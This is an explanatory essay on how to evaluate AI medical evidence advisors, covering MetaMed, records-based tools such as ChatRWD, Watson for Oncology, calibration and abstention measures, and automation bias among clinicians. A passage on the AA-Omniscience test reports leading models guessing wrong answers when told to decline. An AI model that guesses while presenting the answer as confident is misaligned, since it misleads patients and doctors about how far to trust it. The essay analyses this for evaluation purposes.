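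Accounts of MetaMed's prices differ. Pogorelc gives a starting price of about $5,000. The Next Web's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed thinks you should have your own on-demand medical research* (2013) gives roughly $5,000 for every 24 hours of research, which insurance did not usually cover. NHPR's *A New Kind Of Second Opinion* (2013) reports an average of $3,000 to $5,000, though one client's bill reached $250,000. In January 2015, Harper's Magazine put a literature review at $25,000. MetaMed raised its prices over time, which may explain some of the difference.

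The evidence that the reports helped comes from clients. Sandor Gardos, a psychologist, told the radio program that 80 experts had failed to diagnose his condition and that only MetaMed had helped. He was still ill but had a working diagnosis and a treatment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI writer and friend of some of the founders, had a sleep disorder that pushed his bedtime later each day. MetaMed suggested that he take low-dose melatonin five to seven hours before bed instead of one or two hours before. It told him the idea had little or no clinical backing, but he reported that it worked.

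Yudkowsky's case is a good model of safe advice under uncertainty, although one success is little evidence of how often MetaMed was right. The company disclosed how weak the evidence was, the treatment was cheap and easy to stop, and he could see the result within weeks. For the woman considering back surgery, the treatment is neither cheap nor easy to stop, and she could not see the result within weeks.

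Outsiders had doubts from the start. In the comments on *MetaMed*, a LessWrong forum post promoting the service, a statistician who had worked for hospitals compared the company's sample reports with UpToDate, which most academic hospitals already subscribed to, and saw nothing in the reports that UpToDate lacked. The statistician also asked whether MetaMed tracked whether its clients got better, and nobody who replied addressed the question.

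Two senior people later explained the failure differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, the chief executive, writing as thezvi in *The Thing and the Symbolic Representation of The Thing*, blames demand. Well over a hundred people told the company they believed it had, or could get, information that might save their lives, but most of them did not buy. Those who did mostly chose small projects and haggled. The company took more than a year and over forty cases to realize that clients were judging reports by whether they looked expensive. One client showed the staff the kind of packet he or she had hoped for, which was colorful but badly out of date. MetaMed shifted effort to layout and to finding gray-haired doctors who spoke with authority, and raised its prices to cover the cost.

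In *Personalized Medicine For Real*, Constantin, who ran research at the company, puts more of the blame on the company. It tried to do too many things at once, Constantin writes, and needed far more in-house expertise in biology and medicine. Tailoring treatment to a patient's genes, which was part of the sales pitch, had very little application. The researchers almost never found a doctor prescribing an obviously wrong treatment. Constantin thinks they did well at one task, finding cases where standard care had fallen behind the published evidence.

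Even that is hard to verify. One of Constantin's examples is that people with subclinical hypothyroidism, a mild thyroid abnormality, benefit from thyroid hormone. In a 2018 JAMA meta-analysis of 21 randomized trials, Feller and colleagues found that the hormone improved neither quality of life nor thyroid-related symptoms. Constantin does not claim that MetaMed gave a client this advice, but the example shows how an intelligent person can read the literature and be wrongly confident that doctors are mistaken.

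Nobody appears to have measured MetaMed's accuracy. Mowshowitz believes the information was good but concedes that "we will never know for sure." Jaan Tallinn, the company's chairman, said that it handled too few cases to learn from its results. Even forty cases would not have been enough to show that the company's reports were safe, because if an auditor had checked forty and found no serious errors, the true error rate could still have been about 7%.

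The commercial lesson may not apply to AI advisors. MetaMed struggled to sell reports for thousands of dollars, whereas OpenEvidence and ChatGPT are free and have enormous numbers of users. Mowshowitz's observation about clients is more relevant. If seriously ill people who had paid $5,000 judged a report by its appearance, people reading a free, well-formatted answer will probably do the same. If so, a company that improves its product according to what users like will improve the formatting. AI companies have a large advantage over MetaMed because they handle enough cases to learn from, provided they find out what happened to the patients.

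### Answers from the records of similar patients

When no trial fits a patient, doctors can also look at what happened to similar patients. *Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era* (Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland, 2011) describes how doctors at Stanford did this for a 13-year-old girl with lupus. Her complications seemed to raise her risk of a blood clot, but drugs that prevent clots can cause bleeding, and the doctors found no adequate studies on whether to give her one. In less than four hours, one of them searched the hospital's records of 98 children with lupus. Ten had developed clots, including five of the eight who, like the girl, had had pancreatitis. The doctors then gave her a drug to prevent clots.

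In 2014, Longhurst, Harrington and Shah proposed building this into the electronic health record, in *A "green button" for using aggregate patient data at the point of care*. A clinician would press the button and see how similar patients had fared on each treatment. What Stanford went on to offer, the informatics consult, put specialists between the clinician and the data:

1. A clinician sends in a question about a patient, and a physician trained in informatics helps put it into PICO form.
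2. Data specialists write definitions, called phenotypes, that specify which diagnosis codes, prescriptions and test results identify the right patients in the records.
3. The team finds the patients who received each treatment, adjusts for the differences between the groups that the records reveal, and compares outcomes.
4. The physician reviews the result and explains to the clinician what it means and how far to trust it.

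The service includes specialists because a clinician who sees only the final number can't tell whether the phenotypes were right. *Using Aggregate Patient Data at the Bedside via an On-Demand Consultation Service* (Callahan and colleagues, 2021) describes the first 100 requests, how the service worked, and how clinicians used it. It did not test whether patients did better.

The main danger in this method is confounding, which occurs when the patients who got one treatment already differed from those who got the other. Suppose back surgery makes no difference to pain after a year, so that with or without it, 30% of patients with severe symptoms and 10% of those with moderate symptoms are still in serious pain. Surgeons operate mainly on severe cases, so 80% of the surgical patients had severe symptoms, compared with 20% of the others. After a year, 26% of the surgical patients and 14% of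 the rest will be in serious pain, and the operation will seem to have nearly doubled the risk.

An analyst can correct for this by comparing cases of similar severity, but only if the records state each case's severity. Records usually contain diagnosis codes and prescriptions, but they are much less likely to explain why a surgeon decided to operate on a particular patient. Specialist reviewers catch badly built groups more reliably than they catch differences that nobody wrote down.

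Closer matching also leaves fewer patients to compare. If 10,000 people in a database have a condition and the analyst requires a match on five yes-or-no traits, each shared by half of them, about 310 remain, still to be divided between two treatments. The eight children with pancreatitis in the Stanford doctors' comparison were very similar to the girl, but they were a tiny sample.

### Comparing literature and records in 2024

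Atropos Health, a company that grew out of the Stanford service, built ChatRWD, which uses a language model to do much of the specialists' work. It turns a question into a defined comparison, picks phenotypes from a library, writes the database query and summarizes the statistics. In the 2024 study, Low and colleagues ran it on the records of 63 million US patients and compared it with OpenEvidence and three general chatbots, using 50 questions that clinicians had asked or that resembled theirs. Nine physicians rated every answer. An answer counted as "actionable" if at least five of them thought it good enough to justify or change their practice.

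| System | Gave an answer | Relevant and evidence-based | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 58% | 10% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78% | 10% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 2% | 2% |
| OpenEvidence | 86% | 24% | 30% |
| ChatRWD | 94% | 58% | 44% |

The chatbot rows are now outdated. Those models answered from memory, and between a quarter and nearly half of their citations could not be found on PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The comparison between ChatRWD and OpenEvidence is less dated because it depends less on the model than on where the evidence comes from. Reviewers judged 23 questions to be novel, meaning that a search found no obviously matching study. On those questions, physicians found 52% of ChatRWD's answers actionable, compared with 9% of OpenEvidence's. On the 27 questions with existing literature, OpenEvidence did better, at 48% to ChatRWD's 37%. At least one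 of the two systems gave an actionable answer to 60% of all the questions.

Low and colleagues conclude that the two approaches complement each other. That seems right in principle, but the size of ChatRWD's advantage is doubtful. Many of the researchers worked for Atropos, and the team chose only questions that ChatRWD could potentially answer. The physicians knew which system had written each answer, and they agreed only modestly on which answers were actionable (Fleiss' kappa 0.38). Two of the 50 questions are identical. Some of the novel questions may be novel because few patients need the answer, such as whether people taking statins or niacin, both cholesterol drugs, stay in the hospital longer after gallbladder surgery.

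The errors are more informative than the ranking. The physicians found a study design mistake in 45% of ChatRWD's answers, and a major one in 19%. In one case, the migraine medications included antibiotics. In another, a group meant to contain leg surgery patients included people who had had arm surgery. OpenEvidence had design problems in only 7% of its answers, none of them major, but most of its answers only partly matched the question. Literature-based advisors tend to answer a similar question instead of the one asked, which readers can often see from the cited abstract. When a records-based advisor answers the right question using the wrong patients, readers have to inspect the phenotypes (the definitions used to select patients and treatments from the records) to find out. ChatRWD lets users review and change these before the analysis runs, although many clinicians won't have the time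 or training to do so.

The physicians in the study judged whether each answer looked relevant and well supported, but nobody compared the answers with a known truth, such as the result of a later randomized trial. An answer can look well supported and still be biased by confounding. SciConBench is newer and much larger, but it scores answers against published reviews, so it cannot test answers to the novel questions for which a records-based tool is most useful.

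### Watson for Oncology and agreement with experts

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The system took a cancer patient's details and sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Hospitals in several countries adopted it. Most of the published evidence for it came from studies of concordance, the share of cases in which Watson and a hospital's doctors agreed.

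The best-known result came from a cancer center in Bengaluru, India. In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, published in 2018, Somashekhar and colleagues compared Watson's recommendations with those of the center's panel of specialists for 638 breast cancers and reported 93% concordance. They counted a case as agreement if the panel's choice fell into either of Watson's top two categories. Agreement with the panel's original decisions, made up to two years earlier, was 73%. It rose to 93% after the panel reconsidered the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, without being told Watson's advice. Reconsidering them was reasonable because treatments and guidelines had changed in the meantime. But the panel did not reconsider the cases in which it had agreed, so the review could not lower the agreement rate.

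Even a flawless concordance study would be weak evidence of benefit. Suppose each case has one best treatment and the experts choose it 80% of the time. A system that copies the experts will score 100% for agreement but be right only 80% of the time, while a system that is always right will score only 80% for agreement. At 93% agreement, a system could be right in anywhere from 73% to 87% of cases, depending on who was right when they disagreed.

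Agreement also depends on which doctors' habits a system has learned. *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology*, a South Korean study by Lee and colleagues, also from 2018, found that doctors had chosen Watson's recommended treatment for only 49% of colon cancer patients. It used a stricter count than the Indian study and covered a different cancer, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Doctors in Seoul and New York can differ because insurers pay for different drugs or because one group's patients are older, and such a disagreement doesn't show that either side is wrong.

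Good average results can hide serious errors. In July 2018, the health news outlet STAT published *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments*, by Ross and Swetlitz, which reported on internal IBM documents describing such advice. In one example, Watson suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding for a man with lung cancer who was already bleeding severely. The cancer center involved said that this happened in testing and that no real patient had received the advice. According to the documents, doctors had trained Watson largely on hypothetical patients, so the system had learned what a few specialists would prescribe and nothing about how patients fared afterward. IBM sold most of its Watson Health business in 2022 without having published a trial showing that patients did better when their doctors used the system.

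Agreement with specialists is still worth measuring as a first screen, because a system that regularly contradicts them needs a very good explanation. Evaluators can learn more from the disagreements, which they can give to independent experts who do not know which advice came from the machine. They can also follow the patients to see who was right. Finding out whether the advice helps requires comparing the outcomes of patients whose doctors had the system with those of similar patients whose doctors did not, preferably with the doctors assigned at random.

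## Calibration: whether stated confidence can guide a decision

Most people who consult an evidence advisor cannot wait for a trial of the advisor itself. They have its advice and usually some indication of confidence, such as "probably", "90%" or "strong evidence". If these indications are accurate, people can act on the confident advice and have the rest checked.

### What "strong evidence" can mean

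Suppose an advisor tells the woman with the slipped disc that there is strong evidence that surgery works. She could take this to mean that the advisor has probably reported the trials correctly, that the trials are trustworthy (the certainty of evidence that GRADE measures), or that surgery will probably work for her.

The probability that an advisor's statement is correct, the certainty of the evidence behind it, and the chance that a treatment will help a particular person can differ widely. For example, "Nobody yet knows whether the DASH diet prevents heart attacks" is very likely a correct statement, although the certainty of the evidence behind it is low. An advisor may also accurately report excellent trials of a drug that prevents a stroke in only 5 of every 100 people who take it. Someone who hears "strong evidence" and concludes "this will probably help me" has overestimated her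 chance of benefiting many times over.

A patient's estimate of whether a treatment will help her depends partly on how likely the advisor is to be right. Suppose the advisor reports that surgery leaves 70% of patients like her better off, and there is an 80% chance that this report is correct. If it is wrong, the true figure is 30%. Her chance of benefiting is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. MedEvidence found that AI systems make more mistakes when the evidence is weak, so a low certainty grade is a reason to check the advisor's reading as well as to doubt the trials.

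She can separate the meanings by asking how sure the advisor is about what the trials found, how good the trials were, and how many people out of 100 like her would be better off with surgery than without it.

### Measuring calibration

An advisor is calibrated if its statements prove right as often as its stated confidence implies. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be right. In symbols, for every level of confidence *p* that the advisor uses,

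P(right | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

To check an advisor's calibration, an evaluator needs many answers, each with a stated confidence and a known correct answer to compare it with. The table shows a hypothetical set of 100 answers from an overconfident advisor.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.25 | 11.6 |
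| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 5.0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size. If group *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *N* answers, with average confidence *c*ₖ and share right *a*ₖ, then

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Here the weighted average is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.14, so the stated confidence differs from actual accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points.

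The Brier score works on single answers. If *p*ᵢ is the confidence stated for answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. Lower scores are better. The overconfident advisor scores 26.6/100 = 0.266, worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% every time.

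Measuring calibration precisely takes many answers. The 26 right answers out of 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 78%. With 400 answers and the same share right, the range narrows to about 60% to 70%. Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average. If an advisor's "80%" statements are right 90% of the time about drugs and 70% of the time about operations, they may look calibrated overall, but a patient considering an operation would be misled. The result also depends on who judges the answers. Doctors often disagreed when they labeled facts for SciConBench, so an advisor that looks well calibrated by one doctor's labels could look overconfident by another's.

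### Calibration without discrimination

Discrimination is the ability to assign higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. An advisor can have it without being well calibrated, and vice versa.

The overconfident advisor was right 60 times out of 100. Suppose a second advisor gives the same answers but states 60% confidence in each. It is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to check because they all have the same confidence. A third advisor states 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% in the other 40, of which 6 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated and right 60 times in total, but its user can find most of the errors by checking the answers marked 15%.

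A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means it is perfect.

| Advisor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.14 | 0.266 | 0.56 |
| Always states 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| States 90% or 15% | 0 | 0.105 | 0.88 |

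Judged by ECE alone, the advisor that always states 60% ties for best. The Brier score does better because it responds to both properties. When every answer in a group has the same stated confidence, and *q* is the overall share right, the score splits into

Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*a*ₖ − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term penalizes poor calibration, the second rewards discrimination, and the third depends only on how often the advisor is right. For the overconfident advisor, the score is 0.029 − 0.003 + 0.240. Because the discrimination term is so small, a user would learn very little from this advisor's confidence even if its calibration were fixed.

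Tests on medical questions have found the same weakness in real models. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), Omar and colleagues asked 12 models to answer 1,965 multiple-choice questions and give a confidence score with each answer. GPT-4o got 74% right with an average confidence of 63%, while the much smaller Qwen2-7B got 46% right with an average confidence of 76%. For every model, average confidence was at most about five percentage points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A user who relied on those scores to choose which answers to check would have done little better than choosing at random. However, newer models have replaced all 12, and exam questions are easier to mark than treatment advice.

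### The treatment threshold

How much confidence a person needs depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Pauker and Kassirer brought the standard calculation into medicine in 1975. Let *p* be the chance that a treatment would help this person, *B* the net benefit if it does, and *H* the net harm if she takes it and it doesn't. Compared with no treatment, the expected gain from treatment is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

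She should have the treatment if this is positive. Rearranging gives

*p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If an unhelpful operation would do three times as much harm as a helpful one would do good, then *B* = 1, *H* = 3 and the threshold is 0.75.

Suppose an advisor gives a 90% chance that the operation will help. That is above 0.75, and the expected gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so she should have it. But if an evaluator has found that this advisor's "90%" statements are right only 65% of the time, the expected gain becomes 0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.4, and she should decline. Out of 100 people in her position, 65 would gain 1 unit each and 35 would lose 3 each, a net loss of 40. The decision changed only because the advisor's confidence was corrected, since its evidence and her values stayed the same.

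Overconfidence of this size reverses the decision only when the threshold lies between 65% and 90%, meaning the harm is between about 1.9 and 9 times the benefit. For a cheap treatment that is easy to stop, such as taking melatonin a few hours earlier, the threshold is so low that 65% and 90% lead to the same choice. For many operations and for drugs with serious side effects, the threshold may well fall within that range.

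The *p* in this formula has to be the chance that the treatment helps this person. If an advisor is 90% sure that it has reported the trials correctly, using 0.9 for *p* is a mistake even if the advisor is perfectly calibrated. The formula also covers only two options. In 1980, Pauker and Kassirer added the option of doing a test first, and the woman with the slipped disc could also wait six weeks. People are rarely sure of *B* and *H*, so it makes sense to try a few plausible values. If small changes in these values change the decision, she has good reason to get a second opinion before acting.

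### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence level from a model is to ask for one. The model may answer with a word or a number, but neither necessarily reflects anything it has calculated. Polzak and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models overstate their confidence when they express it in words, and that training on human feedback makes this worse. Readers also attach different probabilities to the same words.

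A developer can also use token probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or word fragment. On a question with fixed options, the probability it assigns to "yes" or "B" can serve as its confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base model's probabilities were well calibrated on exam questions, but that the later training that turned it into a usable assistant made them less well calibrated. The method works less well for free text. A true conclusion can be worded in hundreds of ways, so each wording has a low probability, which doesn't measure how likely the conclusion is to be true. Most products also don't show users these probabilities.

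The remaining common method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers favor surgery, the confidence is 80%. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) describes a version that groups answers by meaning, so that two wordings of one conclusion count as agreement, and treats a wide spread of meanings as a warning. Anyone can try a crude version by asking the same question in several new chats.

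Asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals only the errors that vary from run to run. If a model fails to pool three inconclusive CPR trials and instead concludes that there is no difference, it may well do so every time, and ten identical wrong answers will look like certainty. When an advisor searches the literature, its runs may also disagree because they found different papers. That disagreement is useful information about the search, but only if each run searches afresh.

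A single confidence figure for a long answer is hard to interpret, whichever method a product uses. If an answer contains ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Confidence in the one or two claims the decision depends on is much more useful than confidence in the whole answer.

### Recalibration

If an advisor's "90%" statements are right 65% of the time, its developer can make it display 65% instead. The developer tests the advisor on questions with known answers, compares its stated confidence with its accuracy, and fits a rule that converts stated confidence into expected accuracy. The rule may be a lookup table for ranges of stated confidence or a smooth curve. For token probabilities, a common method called temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities.

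With enough data and a flexible enough rule, the corrected confidence will approximately match accuracy on new questions if they come from the same mix as the questions used to fit the rule, and if the system has not changed. Both conditions can easily fail. A rule fitted on questions about common drugs may not work for questions about pregnancy, and a company that replaces the underlying model has to fit the rule again.

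Recalibration also doesn't change discrimination, as long as the rule keeps the order of the confidence levels. Correcting the overconfident advisor's 90%, 70% and 50% to 65%, 60% and 50% lowers its Brier score from 0.266 to 0.237, only slightly better than the 0.240 it would get by stating 60% every time. Recalibration is still worth doing, because it would have kept the woman in the example from having an operation based on a stated confidence of 90% when the correct figure was 65%.

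### Abstention

An advisor can also decline to answer when its confidence falls below a cutoff. This lowers its coverage, the share of questions it answers, but can also lower the error rate among those answers. How much the error rate falls depends on the advisor's discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the advisor that states 90% or 15% declined everything in its lower group, its coverage would be 60% and its error rate would fall from 40% to 10%. If the overconfident advisor answered only at 90%, its coverage would be 40% and its error rate would still be 35%.

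A developer can use questions with known answers to choose the cutoff and obtain a guarantee such as "with 95% confidence, fewer than one in ten of the answers we give are wrong". Like recalibration, this assumes that future questions resemble the test questions. For some advisors, no cutoff will achieve the target error rate.

Doctors seem to want this kind of safeguard when an AI system acts on its own. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs. About two-thirds (67.4%) would not permit AI agents to prescribe unless a calibrated mechanism halted low-confidence cases and sent them to a clinician. The clinicians also compared agents that had a calibrated or uncalibrated mechanism with an agent that had none, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better for patient safety. The calibrated mechanism averaged 3.71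 and the uncalibrated one 2.06, so on average they thought an unreliable safeguard was worse than none. These are opinions about hypothetical systems, mostly from clinicians at one university's hospitals, and LaRocco and colleagues expect some negative bias in them. The low rating for the uncalibrated mechanism still makes sense, because a doctor who expects the system to flag doubtful cases has less reason to check the others.

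### Conformal methods

With conformal methods, an advisor returns a set of possible answers large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. MedEvidence's five-answer format makes the steps easy to show.

1. The developer takes *n* questions with known answers that the system has not trained on. For each one, the developer records a misfit score, which is 1 minus the confidence that the system gave to the correct answer.
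2. The developer chooses a tolerable error rate α, ranks the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, this is the 90th score.
3. For a new question, the system keeps every answer whose misfit score is no higher than that cutoff.

The set might contain "higher" and "no difference", which a patient would read as meaning that the treatment either helps or does nothing. The probability that the set contains the right answer is at least 1 − α, even if the system's confidence is badly calibrated, because poor confidence produces larger sets. This requires exchangeability, which means roughly that the new question could have come from the same pile as the test questions, in any order.

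The guarantee is an average over all questions. Suppose a system with α = 0.1 handles 1,000 questions and returns a single answer for 800 and all five options for the other 200. The 200 full sets always contain the right answer but don't narrow the choice. All 100 permitted misses can then fall among the 800 single answers, in which case only 87.5% of those would be right. The rate could be much lower for one type of patient. A product that advertised "90% guaranteed" without explaining this would mislead most of its users.

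Treatment advice usually comes as free text rather than a choice among five options. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts conformal prediction to free text by removing the least certain claims from each answer until a chosen share of answers contain no false claims. This addresses false statements but not omissions. If the method removes a warning about bleeding, the shorter answer may be more dangerous than the original, even if everything left in it is true.

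### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures how often models answer wrongly when they could have declined. Its test, AA-Omniscience, asks for short facts in six domains, one of which is health. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions. The models have no search tools, and the prompt instructs them to answer only if confident because declining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

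incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model got wrong or declined. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 20 and declines 20 has a rate of 50%, although only 20% of its responses are wrong.

The rates for leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in mid-November, gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

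We can work out what a user of the October models would see because the firm also publishes a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). That score determines the figures for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | Guessing rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Share right when it commits to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
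| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than either Gemini model, but it also gives several times as many wrong answers. The last column, which leaves out partly correct answers, is the most relevant to someone who already has an answer. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a rate of 59% would mean about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions if it got 68 right. The highest accuracy listed on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page around the start of November was 68%, held by Claude Fable 5.1.

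A model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. In the original 2025 test, Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its guessing rate was 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly, and its guessing rate was 26%. These rates cannot be compared directly with the 2026 ones because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions for version 1.1, dropping those that had become too easy or were public and revising ambiguous ones. The current set has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

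Companies also publish their own figures, which can change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI improved some of Astra's published results and kept changing others after the model's launch. A buyer comparing products should ask how and when a company calculated a figure before relying on it.

The guessing rate does not measure calibration. The grader marks a response as not attempted only when it contains no answer, so a wrong guess labeled "30% sure" would count as incorrect even from a perfectly calibrated model. The test also forbids searching, which is most of what an evidence advisor does, and the headline figures average over law, software and other fields besides health. The test does show that some leading models often guess when they lack the answer, even when explicitly instructed to decline. It would not be surprising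 if they sometimes did the same when a literature search found nothing, but this needs its own test. Neither SciConBench nor MedEvidence compares a system's stated confidence with its accuracy.

The net score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, so a model gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds 50%. This is the treatment threshold with *B* = *H*, which assumes that a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good. If a wrong answer about an operation is three times as bad as a right one is good, the model should answer only above 75%, and a model tuned to maximize the net score will guess too often. An ordinary accuracy score is worse because it counts declining the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers the score.

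### What it costs to decline

An advisor that declined every question would never be wrong, but it would help nobody. The people it turned away would still have to decide, with help from a doctor, a search engine or a relative, or with no help. Such an advisor would have scored 0 in the original AA-Omniscience results and ranked fourth out of 36 models, a limitation that Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

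The figures for the October models give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose that everyone who gets no full answer from a model goes to another source with a fixed error rate. The table shows how many people per 100 would then end up with a wrong answer from either the model or the other source.

| Error rate of the other source | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
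| 10% | 7 | 8 | 19 |
| 40% | 22 | 20 | 24 |
| 70% | 37 | 31 | 29 |

The most cautious model is best if the other source is wrong less than about 20% of the time, and the model that guesses most is best if that source is wrong more than about 63% of the time. A hospital doctor who can easily ask a specialist should probably prefer a system that often declines to answer. Someone who would otherwise ask strangers on a forum may be better off with a system that guesses, especially if it labels its guesses as guesses.

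These calculations assume that a wrong answer is equally harmful whether it comes from a machine or a neighbor, and they use general knowledge questions in place of treatment decisions. They also assume that the other source is as accurate on the questions the model declines as on the rest. But an advisor with good discrimination declines hard questions, so the other source will often do worse on them than its overall record suggests.

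The problem is most serious where nobody has much evidence. Trials usually exclude pregnant women, so an advisor with a strict confidence cutoff will decline many questions about drugs in pregnancy. A woman with epilepsy who gets no answer might stop her medication on a relative's advice, which could be more dangerous for her and the baby than continuing it. It would be much safer for the advisor to decline to recommend a drug but still tell her not to stop suddenly, summarize the little research that exists, and direct her to her neurologist or a service that specializes in drugs in pregnancy.

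The reason a system is unsure should affect what it shows instead of a recommendation. LaRocco and colleagues distinguish cases in which the medicine is ambiguous, because good evidence supports several options, from cases in which the model has data on too few similar patients. When the medicine was ambiguous, 71.0% of the clinicians wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted no recommendation. When the model had too little data, 46.9% wanted no recommendation and 36.9% still wanted the options. The same distinction would help the woman with the slipped disc. If the trials show that surgery and waiting are both reasonable, her own priorities should decide, because more expertise won't. If the advisor found nothing about people with her condition, a surgeon may know the answer.

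## Automation bias in professionals and the working arrangements that reduce it

A surgeon who could answer the woman's question about her slipped disc unaided may give a worse answer after reading an evidence advisor's reply. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition from Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of mistake automation bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

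If the surgeon books an early operation because the advisor wrongly recommended it, that is an error of commission. If the advisor's list of surgical risks leaves out the danger of continuing the patient's blood thinner, and the surgeon takes the list as complete, that is an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to catch because there is no wrong statement for the surgeon to look up. Evidence advisors create many opportunities for them because they often leave out points that expert reviewers include.

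Professionals made both mistakes before chatbots existed. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes the opposite problem among doctors reading mammograms. When the computer failed to mark an abnormality, many did not act on it, and on ambiguous images they took the absence of a mark as a reason not to call the woman back.

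### The earlier evidence

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies in *Automation bias* (2012). In the few whose results they could pool, wrong advice from clinical decision support raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% compared with working without the software (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). If unaided clinicians get 30% of such cases wrong, clinicians with wrong advice would get about 38% wrong. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians dropped their own correct decision for the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases.

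In *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), Lyell and Coiera found that health care studies had observed automation bias in people doing a single task, such as making a diagnosis. Researchers who study pilots and plant operators had mostly thought it arises when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera proposed that the difficulty of checking a system's output matters more than the number of tasks, and that people defer to the system more when checking is harder.

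If that is right, automation bias is a particular problem with evidence advisors. A doctor can check a drug dose in seconds, but checking a conclusion that rests on 33 citations could take a day. Doctors are also most likely to ask about unfamiliar fields, where checking is hardest.

The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* fits this account. Interruptions and more complex tasks did not make automation bias worse, although the researchers had expected them to. Participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong. But they made far fewer errors when the alerts were right, so turning the software off would have done more harm than good if most alerts were right.

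Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%.

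### A trial with planted errors

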